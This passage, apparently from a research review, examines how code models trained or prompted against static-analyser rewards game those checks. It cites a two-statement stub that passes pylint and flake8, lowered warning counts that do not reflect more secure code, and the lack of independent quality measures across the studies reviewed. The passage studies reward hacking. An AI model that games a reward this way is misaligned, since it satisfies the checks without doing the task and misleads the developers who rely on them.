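The evidence is strongest for tests. The collapse in REAL came from a reward without tests, while Kadam's reward included them and caused no collapse. In the studies he reviewed, loops that preserved correctness mostly had a test gate. AutoSafeCoder, which lacked an effective one, reduced Bandit's findings, but its pass rate on HumanEval fell from 90.85% to 87.80%. A gate catches only what its tests check, and Kadam's loop had one but still lost correctness on HumanEval+ and, with Opus 5.5, on DeepSWE. Tests also don't check whether the next programmer can follow the code, so a gate stops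 a model from returning stubs but does little about clean-looking code that is hard to change.

Combining reward signals does not reliably improve results. When Ouyang and colleagues added their rewards together, every combination lowered DiffuCoder's HumanEval score from its starting point of 0.652, to as low as 0.476, although static checking alone had raised it to 0.677. Introducing the rewards one at a time recovered most of the loss. Adding more static analysers helps even less against gaming, because they miss the same problems. The two-statement `evens` stub, for example, passes both pylint and flake8. A second signal is useful if it comes from a different kind of check, such as running the code.

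Independent measures reveal gaming, though they do not prevent it, and the literature mostly lacks them. Only 70 of the 628 studies in Kadam's review measured any aspect of quality other than the one they targeted. An independent measure can change the results. In his comparison of security techniques, 23 of 29 triggered fewer warnings from a rule-based detector than best-of-n did, but only six beat best-of-n on a benchmark whose tests check that the code both works and is secure.

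Maintainability has no equally good independent test. Kadam's judge agrees fairly well with his human raters, but both gave opinions on code they did not have to change, as did the experts in the Java benchmark. None of the studies in this section timed programmers working on code from a model trained or prompted to satisfy an analyser. Kadam says analyser loops and training of this kind suit teams that use the same analysers as acceptance checks, but that the lower counts they produce are not evidence of more readable code.
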